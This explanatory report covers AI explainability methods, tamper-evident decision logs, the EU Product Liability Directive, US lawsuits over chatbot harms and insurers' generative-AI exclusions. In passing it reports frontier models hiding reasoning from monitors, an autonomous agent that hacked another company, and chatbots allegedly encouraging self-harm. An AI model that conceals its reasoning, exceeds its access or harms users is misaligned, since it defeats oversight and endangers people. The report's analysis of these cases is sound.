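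Different methods can also give different answers about the same decision. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) found that common methods often disagree about which features matter most, and that data scientists tend to choose between them by rules of thumb. An auditor could run several methods and check whether they agree, but agreement would be only mildly reassuring, because methods that alter inputs in similar ways can make the same mistake.

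Sheh and Monteath (2026) give a more basic reason for caution in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*. Infinitely many explanations can fit a given decision, but only one matches the process that produced it. They call the others post-hoc rationalisations. LIME, Shapley values and gSMILE all work this way, from outside the decision process. A rationalisation may be enough to help a customer understand a service robot, but for compliance and accident investigation, Sheh and Monteath want explanations drawn from the decision process itself. A small decision tree can provide one, since an investigator can follow its branches. A neural network's full list of weights also accurately describes what it computed, but a person can't follow it.

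They add that investigators often need to know how the model came to work as it does. If a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, a heat map may show which part of the turtle caused the mistake. Finding the training images that led to the mistake would help predict where the system will repeat it.

### When the explainer has an interest in the result

Suppose the sepsis software raises an alert at any risk above 0.50. Doctors give the patient antibiotics, and the patient has a severe allergic reaction. It then turns out that the patient was breathing normally and the breathing monitor was faulty. The hospital's insurer pays the claim and tries to recover the money from the monitor's manufacturer.

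The insurer would prefer the healthy-adult baseline, under which breathing accounts for 0.25 of the 0.60 increase in risk, or 42 per cent. The manufacturer would prefer the ward baseline, under which breathing accounts for 0.10 of a 0.50 increase, or 20 per cent, and either side could present its calculation honestly.

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck, Raidl and von Luxburg generalize from conflicts like this. People usually demand an explanation when their interests differ from those of whoever supplies it, as when a bank refuses someone a loan. The supplier chooses the method, the settings and the baseline, and the recipient cannot show that another choice would have been right because there is no correct explanation to compare with. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot provide the transparency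 that laws seek from them. Developers can also deliberately produce misleading explanations.

The argument is convincing when the developer supplies the explanation and the outsider sees nothing else. It is weaker if the auditor chooses the method and baseline before seeing any results, or computes the explanation independently. Methods like gSMILE make independent computation practical. Someone who can query the model freely could also test it directly, but there are far too many possible tests to run them all. The newsgroup explanation was valuable because it suggested which words to test.

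Counterfactual explanations are easier to check than some others. Mestre and colleagues recommend that the bank give one to customers who dispute a blocked payment, for example that the payment would have gone through if it had been below £120 and the merchant had been in the customer's home country. Anyone with access to the model can change those two inputs and see whether the payment goes through. This makes a false explanation hard to defend, though the bank can still choose which of several true ones to offer.

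### Explanations as corroborating evidence

*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) partly answers these objections. Two NHS standards already require a clinical safety case and a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and how the organisation controls it. Gigiu would add explanations to these documents at five stages, from identifying hazards to monitoring the system in use. The explanations would be "corroborative rather than conclusive", alongside tests of performance, bias and safety. Gigiu is an independent researcher, and the NHS has not adopted the proposal.

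The proposal includes a simulated sepsis model. Shapley values averaged over many patients show that it relies heavily on age and white blood cell count and gives little weight to lactate and breathing rate, so it might miss unusual cases. The safety team enters this in the hazard log and has the model retrained. The team then uses LIME to check whether individual predictions make medical sense. Once the model is in use, regular audits check for changes in which features matter. Nobody has yet tried the scheme in a working hospital.

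It is sensible to use explanations as corroboration, but they are weaker corroboration than one might expect. A surprising explanation, such as one that highlights message headers, gives the safety team something specific to investigate. An explanation that matches what doctors expected adds little evidence, because an unfaithful method can also highlight plausible features. Reviewers who accepted every plausible explanation as confirmation would repeat the weakness of gSMILE's accuracy test.

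### Neurons and visible reasoning

Researchers hope to explain the decisions of large language models better by examining the models' internals. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most individual neurons are understandable, contrary to the standard view that they mix unrelated concepts and so reveal little when examined one at a time. Cammarata estimates that, if positive and negative activations are counted separately, roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in one open model have one main function. The following month, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

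These results bring us somewhat closer to the kind of explanation that Sheh and Monteath want. An examiner who knew what a neuron represented could switch it off and see whether the model's answer changed. But a single answer involves many neurons, and a list of what each one represents does not explain how they combined to produce it. The examiner also needs access to the model's internals.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like an explanation anyone can read. Gigiu's proposal counts summaries of this reasoning as evidence, but the reasoning is becoming less dependable. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. An investigator who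 opens the record after an accident may therefore find the decisive step missing. The institute adds that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning, so companies still have good reason to keep it.

### What an explanation record should hold

An explanation is traceable if somebody else can reproduce it later. Gigiu recommends keeping explanations under version control and linking them to digital fingerprints of the model and data. Mestre and colleagues note that bank compliance officers need tamper-evident logs to reconstruct why a model blocked a particular payment. Together with the problems above, these points suggest what the record of an explanation should contain.

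| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model version | A fingerprint of the exact model, plus any standing instructions from the operator |
| Input and output | The data as the model received them, and the result it returned |
| Method | The explanation method and the version of the software that ran it |
| Settings | The number of altered inputs, how the method weighted them, and the random seed |
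| Baseline | What "absent" meant for each feature, and who chose it |
| Faithfulness test | Which test somebody ran on this model, and the result |
| Time | When the model made the decision, and when somebody computed the explanation |
| Log entry | The record's place in a tamper-evident log |

The record should include the times of both the decision and the explanation because a company may compute the explanation months later, when a claim arrives. By then it may have replaced the model, and an explanation of the new version would not show why the old one made the decision. The random seed lets an auditor repeat the sampling. Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so the record should include the settings that control this variation.

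In a common design for a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one. If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy stored in the next entry. The company could still rewrite the whole chain, so it should regularly deposit the latest fingerprint with an outsider, such as its auditor or insurer. This will not expose decisions the company never logged or false readings from a faulty monitor.

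A sound log can prove which version of the model ran, when, on what input, and what output it returned. It can also prove which explanation someone computed and with what settings, but not that the explanation is faithful. Even a perfect log of a model's written reasoning proves only that the model wrote those words. The logs that the AI Act and EASA call for are therefore most useful to an investigator who can also run the model again.

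In the sepsis dispute, both sets of Shapley values give breathing the smaller contribution. But if the insurer reruns the same version with the patient's true, normal breathing rate, the risk is 0.30, well below the alert threshold. Without the faulty reading there would have been no alert, whatever its share in an explanation. To establish this, the insurer needs the original input and a working copy of the model. A hospital that rents a language model from another company may have kept the input but have no control over the model.

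## Proving a defect: the EU Product Liability Directive and the American lawsuits

Someone injured by an AI system often needs records that the manufacturer or a hospital holds. Liability law determines whether the claimant can get them and who loses the case if they are missing.

A claimant generally has to show that the defendant was careless or that its product was defective, that this caused the harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind. The claimant also has to sue someone the law holds responsible, such as the developer, a component supplier or the importer.

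Harm is usually the easiest element to prove, because a patient has medical records. Defect and causation are harder. When software misses a tumour, there is no broken part for an engineer to examine, as there might be after a brake failure. A single miss doesn't prove a defect either, because software that finds 99 tumours in 100 will miss one even when it works as designed. To prove causation, the claimant has to show what would have happened if the software had been safer, and the manufacturer holds most of the evidence.

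### What the new directive covers

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May from the original text's 9 December. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

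Software now counts as a product under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). According to the recitals, this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system is a manufacturer. Information is not a product, however, so nobody can use the directive to sue over the contents of an e-book. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's bad medical advice is information or the behaviour of a product. The second reading seems more likely, because the recitals class AI providers as manufacturers.

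A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including some misuse, and how any ability to learn after launch affects the product. A manufacturer cannot make a dangerous product legally safe by listing everything that might go wrong.

Under the Directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, or the loss of private data. If recruitment software rejected an applicant because of her sex, she would have to claim under another law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement. National law still governs fault-based claims.

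Suppose a small company builds a symptom checker on a language model that it rents from a larger company. If a defect in the model harms a patient, she can sue either company for the full amount, and the two can then argue over who should bear it. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue its importer or authorised representative. If the small company had instead used a free model that volunteers released non-commercially, it would have to pay alone. No contract or national law can cap what the patient receives.

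### Updates and defences

Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. The new directive keeps that defence except when the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates, which for a cloud service means until it shuts the service down.

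A manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge. This defence is weaker for opaque AI than it might seem because, under the recitals, the test is the most advanced research accessible, not what the company knew, and it covers the whole period in which the company controlled the product. If researchers showed in 2028 that models of a certain type misread images from a common scanner, a company still updating such a model in 2029 could hardly claim that the fault was undiscoverable.

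### Disclosure and presumptions

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who reads a document. It can also require the defendant to present technical evidence in an understandable form, so a file of model weights would probably not be enough.

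In some situations, the court presumes part of the case in the claimant's favour unless the defendant proves otherwise.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| The product obviously malfunctions in foreseeable use | Defect |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation |
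| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever of the two is likely and too hard to prove, or both |

The last row matters most for AI. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of excessive difficulty, and a claimant need not explain how the system's characteristics make the causal link hard to prove. She must still show that a defect or a causal link is likely, so an unexplained injury is not enough.

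### One claim with logs and without them

Suppose a company begins selling chest X-ray software in September 2028, just after the AI Act's logging duty starts to apply to medical devices. In 2029 the software reports Maria's X-ray as normal, and no radiologist looks at it. Ten months later a doctor finds lung cancer that has spread. A radiologist says the tumour was visible on the first image. Maria sues the manufacturer for €300,000. Her image, the software's report and the radiologist's opinion are probably enough for a court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence.

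In one version of the case, the records are complete. The log shows that version 4.1 cleared the image without passing it to a radiologist. In the company's own tests, version 4.1 finds 88 tumours in 100, although the company promises 95 in the instructions and the previous version found 97. This is strong evidence of a defect. Late diagnosis is the typical harm from software that misses tumours, so the court presumes causation. The manufacturer can still win by showing that the cancer had already spread when the hospital took the first X-ray.

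Complete records could also defeat the claim. If version 4.1 finds 97 tumours in 100, Maria's may have been one of the three it misses, and a court could decide that the public is not entitled to expect better. Or the log might show that the software flagged the image and a radiologist missed the tumour, in which case her claim should be against the hospital.

In the other version, the court has no logs. If the software cannot record its operation, it violates the AI Act, and the recitals specifically mention missing logging as grounds for presuming a defect. The manufacturer then has to prove, without any record of what the product did, that it was safe. The court also presumes a defect if the manufacturer has logs but withholds them.

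Maria is in a weaker position if the software worked as the law requires but the hospital deleted the logs. The manufacturer has broken no rule and has nothing to disclose. The directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties, so national law determines what she can get from the hospital. She has to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty.

| | Complete logs | No logging function | Hospital deleted the logs |
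|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | Maria proves it from the records | The manufacturer must disprove it | Maria shows that it is likely, then the manufacturer must disprove it |
| Causation | Presumed if the harm is typical | Presumed if the harm is typical | Presumed if the harm is typical, or if a link is likely and too hard to prove |
| Damage | Maria proves it | Maria proves it | Maria proves it |

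Even then, an expert could run version 4.1 on the original image if the hospital has kept the image and the manufacturer has kept that version. If the software misses the tumour again, Maria has good evidence of what happened. The manufacturer also has a reason to keep old versions, because if the software found the tumour in the test, that would suggest something went wrong at the hospital.

The date of sale also matters. If the manufacturer had placed the same product on the market in 2027, the AI Act would not yet have required logging, and Maria would have had to find another mandatory rule that did.

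### Late national laws

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many were behind schedule. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an August survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, including Germany and the Netherlands, whose parliaments were considering them. Seven had taken only first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. A claimant generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so a patient in a late state may have to wait for the national law or persuade a judge to read existing law in line with the directive.

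National laws will also differ. Finland will not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany will keep it for most products. Reed Smith adds that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding wording for "excessive difficulties". This wording could make the presumption easier to obtain in those countries, if it is compatible with the directive, which forbids stricter national rules.

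### The private suits against OpenAI

American claimants rely mostly on state law. They have no general presumption like those in Article 10, but they usually have broad pre-trial discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They alleged that OpenAI could block users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, which is close to the European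 test.

Other claimants add theories that have no obvious counterpart in the directive. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, allege that OpenAI failed to warn users about ChatGPT's humanlike design. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), they also argue that the company competed unfairly by offering what amounts to psychotherapy without a licence. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a later case in which parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept their daughter alive. That claim is the closest to Maria's, except that no certifier had assessed ChatGPT for medical use.

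OpenAI disputes causation and duty. In its November 2025 answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, it denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam Raine's death, stating that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A victim's widow replies that the constitutional right to free speech does not shield the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

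The argument about terms of use would be weaker in Europe. The directive does not let a manufacturer limit its liability by contract, and it counts the predictable behaviour of children as foreseeable use. Causation would be difficult to prove anywhere, because a court has to separate the chatbot's influence from illness, family circumstances and the person's own decisions. Even complete chat records do not show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

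In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve cases so that one judge could manage them. By July there were about two dozen cases, and the claimants' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*).

### The state attorneys general

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) relies on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and on public nuisance, and it seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. It quotes advertisements that present ChatGPT as capable of running a farm or managing a user's healthcare but don't mention that it makes mistakes.

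Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety for a harmful product, and a second as collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, one of which had hacked another AI company in July. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI had launched a version for teenagers in August. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the alleged harms may all predate that version, but also that the campaign group Common Sense Media found some of its protections did not work as intended.

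Texas followed with a lawsuit on 23 October. WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026) reports that the state wants $10,000 per violation, a ban on ChatGPT for minors, and independent safety reviews. A court order for such reviews would create work for outside verifiers without any new law. Klibanoff's *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026) reports that Paxton, the attorney general, was running for the Senate with financial support from Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI. The allegations may still be true, but this support is a reason to read them carefully.

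A deception claim avoids much of the difficulty of proving causation. A state generally has to prove only that the company's statements were likely to mislead consumers, not that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The most useful evidence is therefore evidence of what OpenAI knew when it called the product safe, such as internal test results and warnings from staff. Alabama has already asked for such material. After the July hacking incident, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a subpoena for all potentially relevant documents and data.

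Such claims can also be expensive to settle. Fortune reports that Meta agreed in August to pay $18 billion to resolve claims by nearly every state over harm to children on social media.

### Character.AI and what courts have decided

The most important American ruling so far came in a lawsuit against Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. The central holding, quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, is that the app is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

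The distinction resembles the European one between software and information and is just as hard to apply. A missing age check is a feature of the app, but a sentence that encourages a child to harm himself is both an expression and a result of how the company trained the model. The case did not resolve the question, because Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle with several families.

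The rulings against OpenAI have mostly been procedural, and neither of the two described here establishes that ChatGPT is defective. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a wrongful death suit while a related case went ahead in state court (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The suit was brought by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother and then himself. The same day, another judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended for about three weeks (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026).

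A claimant who proves every part of the case may still not be paid. If the company goes bankrupt, the claimant normally has to share what is left with the company's other creditors, unless there is insurance or a solvent co-defendant, such as Google in Garcia's case. The European directive makes importers and others liable alongside a foreign manufacturer. If they cannot pay either, member states may set up a compensation scheme but do not have to.

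A chatbot company's bankruptcy could also put evidence at risk, because its users' conversations may be deleted or sold with the business. Deleting children's conversations would protect their privacy, but a family that sues later would need them as evidence, so someone has to preserve them.

### What a certificate is worth

European courts presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule, but they do not presume that it is safe because it complies with every rule. If Maria's X-ray software had a notified body's certificate, the manufacturer could use it as evidence of the safety that the public was entitled to expect. The manufacturer would have a complete defence only if complying with the law had caused the defect, which must be rare. Failing to meet a voluntary standard creates no presumption of defect, although a claimant could still mention it. National law determines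 whether Maria could also sue the notified body, as it did in the PIP cases.

American law has a similar imbalance. In most states, complying with a safety regulation helps a manufacturer's defense but does not decide the case, while breaking a safety law can be enough to establish negligence. Four of the eight cases in the motion to consolidate the ChatGPT suits used a theory of that kind, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Connecticut's pilot scheme for licensed verifiers has its own rule on verification evidence.

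Federal approval can protect a company from lawsuits much more than a certificate can. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over medical devices that had passed the Food and Drug Administration's strictest review. Most AI devices enter the American market through a less strict review that generally gives no such protection, and general chatbots have no comparable approval. A certificate could even help a state's case against a company if the company's advertising exaggerated what the certifier had checked.

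### Why insurers read the rules before pricing

An insurer's expected loss depends on how often claimants win as well as on how often the product fails. Suppose a manufacturer of diagnostic software faces ten claims a year for €300,000 each. If claimants win 20 per cent of them, the expected cost is €600,000. If the new presumptions in Article 10 raise that rate to 50 per cent, the expected cost is €1.5 million, although the software has not changed. Good logs that let the manufacturer defeat weak claims might lower the rate to 30 per cent, and the expected cost to €900,000. Underwriters therefore have a reason to ask about logs before quoting a price.

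Disclosure helps insurers when they are the claimants. The directive lets an insurer that has taken over an injured person's rights, usually by paying for the loss, bring the claim in that person's place. A health insurer that paid for Maria's treatment could then ask the manufacturer for its records. The same right would be valuable to the British motor insurers who must pay first and recover the money later.

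Other provisions make losses larger or harder to predict. A claimant has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to sue normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear, so a product sold in 2027 could produce new claims in 2052. A court may also find a product defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. If judges treat a software version as a series, one lost case could establish a defect for every patient whose image that version read.

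The American suits are even harder to price, because juries can award punitive damages and a state can seek a penalty for each violation. Texas wants $10,000 per violation, so a court that counted 100,000 conversations as separate violations could impose $1 billion. Many liability policies do not cover such penalties, but the insurer may still have to pay for years of legal defence.

Covington (2025), another law firm, expects the directive to lead to more claims. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their product, cyber and professional liability policies cover the wider range of losses, including psychological injury and lost data. The Commission must report by December 2030 on how the directive is working, including whether manufacturers can buy product liability insurance.

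## The generative AI exclusions in general liability insurance

An American business that injures a customer or damages someone's property usually relies on its commercial general liability (CGL) policy to pay for lawyers and damages. Insurers wrote the standard wording long before chatbots, so most of these policies neither mention AI losses nor exclude them. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). It generally favours the policyholder, because if the policy covers bodily injury and no exclusion applies, the insurer has to pay for an injury caused by bad advice whether the advice came from an employee or a chatbot.

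Insurers dislike silent cover because it exposes them to risks they have not charged for. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that CGL insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, quotes this and cites an industry estimate that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent. Silent cover is also risky for customers, because a court may decide that the policy does not cover a new kind of claim. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction.

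Hacking caused the same problem about twenty years ago. Insurers found that ordinary property and liability policies might cover data breaches, so they excluded breaches from those policies and sold separate cyber insurance.

### The wording

The Insurance Services Office (ISO, unrelated to the standards organisation), owned by the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms that most CGL insurers base their policies on. In January 2026 it introduced three optional endorsements, which are additions that change a policy's terms. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, wrote its own broader exclusion.

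| Exclusion | Policy it changes | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | CGL | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | CGL | Only personal and advertising injury, such as defamation, arising out of generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
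| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability | Claims arising out of any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI |

The ISO forms define generative AI as any machine-learning software that has learned from data and can "create content or responses". *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' association Big “I”, gives the full definition, which lists text, images, audio, video and code as examples. A chatbot clearly meets the definition. A camera system that rejects faulty parts on a production line only sorts them, but an insurer could argue that each rejection is a "response". ChestLink, which classifies X-rays and then writes a report, is also a borderline case.

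The words "arising out of" may matter even more than the definition. Many American courts take them to require only some causal connection, so AI need not be the main cause of the injury. If a contractor used AI only for one cost estimate, and that estimate contributed to a later claim, the exclusion could apply, according to a researcher quoted in Rosanes (2026), *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. However, Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* points out that courts interpret exclusions narrowly and in favour of cover. The law firm advises policyholders, but the rule is well established. A lawyer told Carrier Management that, as of July 2026, no leading case had settled how it applies to AI.

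Berkley's exclusion is broader in two ways. It defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This definition closely follows the AI Act's and would include credit-scoring software and the camera system. The exclusion also applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI "by any person or entity". CSIS objects that a claimant could therefore remove the defendant's cover by mentioning AI in the complaint, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. A court might reject so broad a reading, but the wording allows an insurer to argue for it.

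### A chatbot's wrong safety advice

Suppose a man buys a petrol generator from a chain of hardware shops. He asks the chain's chatbot whether he can run it in his garage, and the chatbot wrongly answers that this is safe with the door open. He suffers carbon monoxide poisoning and sues the chain for $400,000.

Under a silent CGL policy, the insurer would normally defend the chain and pay any damages up to the policy's limit. With CG 40 47 attached, it could refuse both. With CG 40 48, the claim would still be covered because the buyer suffered a bodily injury. CG 35 08 would matter only if the chain had bought separate products cover, which would then probably not pay. Berkley's exclusion would affect a different lawsuit, such as a shareholder suit accusing the directors of launching the chatbot without testing it.

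The answer is less clear if the chatbot accurately repeated a mistake in the manufacturer's manual. The chain could argue that the claim arose out of the manual, since the buyer would have found the same advice there. The insurer could reply that he did not read the manual and that the advice reached him through generative AI. A similar dispute would follow if an employee had asked a chatbot and passed on its answer.

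The insurer usually has to prove that an exclusion applies, and a chat log would make that easy. In the European X-ray example, good records helped a manufacturer defeat weak claims, but here the chain could lose its cover because of them. The insurer would find it harder to refuse a claim from a business that did not know where its staff used AI. CG 40 47 therefore gives businesses one reason to keep fewer records, though records are still worth keeping because they can also show that AI was not involved.

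The exclusion could cause problems for some businesses even without an accident, because construction contracts often require the contractor to carry standard CGL insurance and few mention AI. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that a contractor whose insurer adds the exclusion may breach such a contract without realising it.

### Filings, approvals and policies

Insurers generally have to file new forms with each state's insurance regulator. They began filing the ISO exclusions about a month after ISO published them in July 2025. By April 2026, AIG, Berkley, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers had filed to use the ISO forms or their own equivalents, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). CSIS puts the total at more than 60 insurance groups. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 filing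 records in 49 states and the District of Columbia by 31 July, of which 2,369 were in force. These are state-level records, so an insurer that filed one form in 40 states would presumably appear 40 times.

State regulators have mostly allowed insurers to exclude AI. On 23 April 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that state commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of large insurers' requests to do so. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Insuraviews, a company that tracks filings, gives an approval rate of about 41 per cent for January to April and a rejection rate below 1 per cent (Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*). The two counts probably cover different filings, and many of those in the Insuraviews data may still have been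 pending. In some states an insurer can use a form if the regulator does not reject it within a set time. Regulators' reasons for objecting included overly broad wording, missing definitions and clauses that removed the insurer's duty to defend the customer.

No reliable public figure exists for how many policies carry the exclusions. The headline of the September article by Rosanes refers to "thousands of CGL policies", but the article's figure of 2,369 is for filing records. Once a form is in force in a state, the insurer may attach it to every policy there or to none. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Carrier Management that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. A co-founder of Testudo, a start-up that insures AI losses, predicted that 95 per cent of insurers would use them immediately, but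 his company would gain customers if they did.

### The insurers' reasons

The strongest reason to refuse AI risks is that many losses could happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of a $100,000 AI claim. Its expected cost is $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, about 100 businesses will claim in a typical year and very rarely more than 130, so $13 million is nearly always enough. Now suppose all 10,000 use the same model, which has a 1 per cent chance each year of a defect that causes all of them to claim. The expected cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one, which premiums a little above $10 million a year could not cover.

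Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers cannot afford a mistake "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They consider dependence on a few models the clearest new problem for insurers, because one failure could affect many insurers' customers at once. This is a good reason to limit cover for a widespread failure, but a weaker reason to exclude the hardware chain's single claim, since an insurer could instead cap the total it pays for any one model's failure.

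Insurers also have few past claims from which to calculate a premium, even for chatbot advice alone. CSIS illustrates the difficulty with losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, over wrong information from Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and attributes them all to systems that confidently generate false content. This exaggerates the difficulty, because the Anthropic settlement concerned pirated books, a different risk that insurers could price or exclude separately.

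It is also unclear who will end up paying. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous year, and CSIS reports that other model providers offer similar terms. If the hardware chain paid $20,000 a year for its chatbot on such terms, an insurer that paid the injured buyer $400,000 and took over the chain's rights could recover at most $20,000 from the provider.

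Finally, insurers often cannot tell how their customers use AI. In a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's insurance market, respondents said it was not always clear whether a customer used AI at all. Without that information, an insurer cannot charge careless firms more than careful ones. Lam argues that exclusions at least let underwriters cover the other risks of customers whose AI use is unclear, when they might otherwise refuse to insure them at all.

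### The objections

John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October 2026 that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty", and that there had been very few claims so far. His colleague Nick Studer said that when AI is part of an existing risk, it will be "impossible to unbundle it" from the other causes (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers have an interest in the matter because they make money by arranging cover, but the generator claim supports Studer's point. HSB's figures suggest that 74 per cent of small businesses already use AI tools (Snape, in *AI liability emerges as “the new cyber” for SMEs*), so disputes about causes could affect a large share of ordinary claims.

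Insurers can rightly reply that policies that don't mention AI are confusing too, but an exclusion as broad as CG 40 47 replaces a dispute about whether the policy covers AI with one about whether AI contributed to the injury. The small number of claims does not show that the risk is small, and it makes the risk hard for insurers to price.

CSIS objects more broadly that insurers are "regulating by withdrawal". Hartford insured a boiler once its owner had repaired it, so owners knew how to get cover. CG 40 47 leaves the hardware chain no similar way to get cover, because it applies however carefully the chain tested its chatbot. CSIS argues that many businesses will treat uninsurable uses of AI as if the law prohibited them. The CSIS paper's recommendations include licensed verifiers, and its sponsor, Fathom, is a nonprofit that promotes them.

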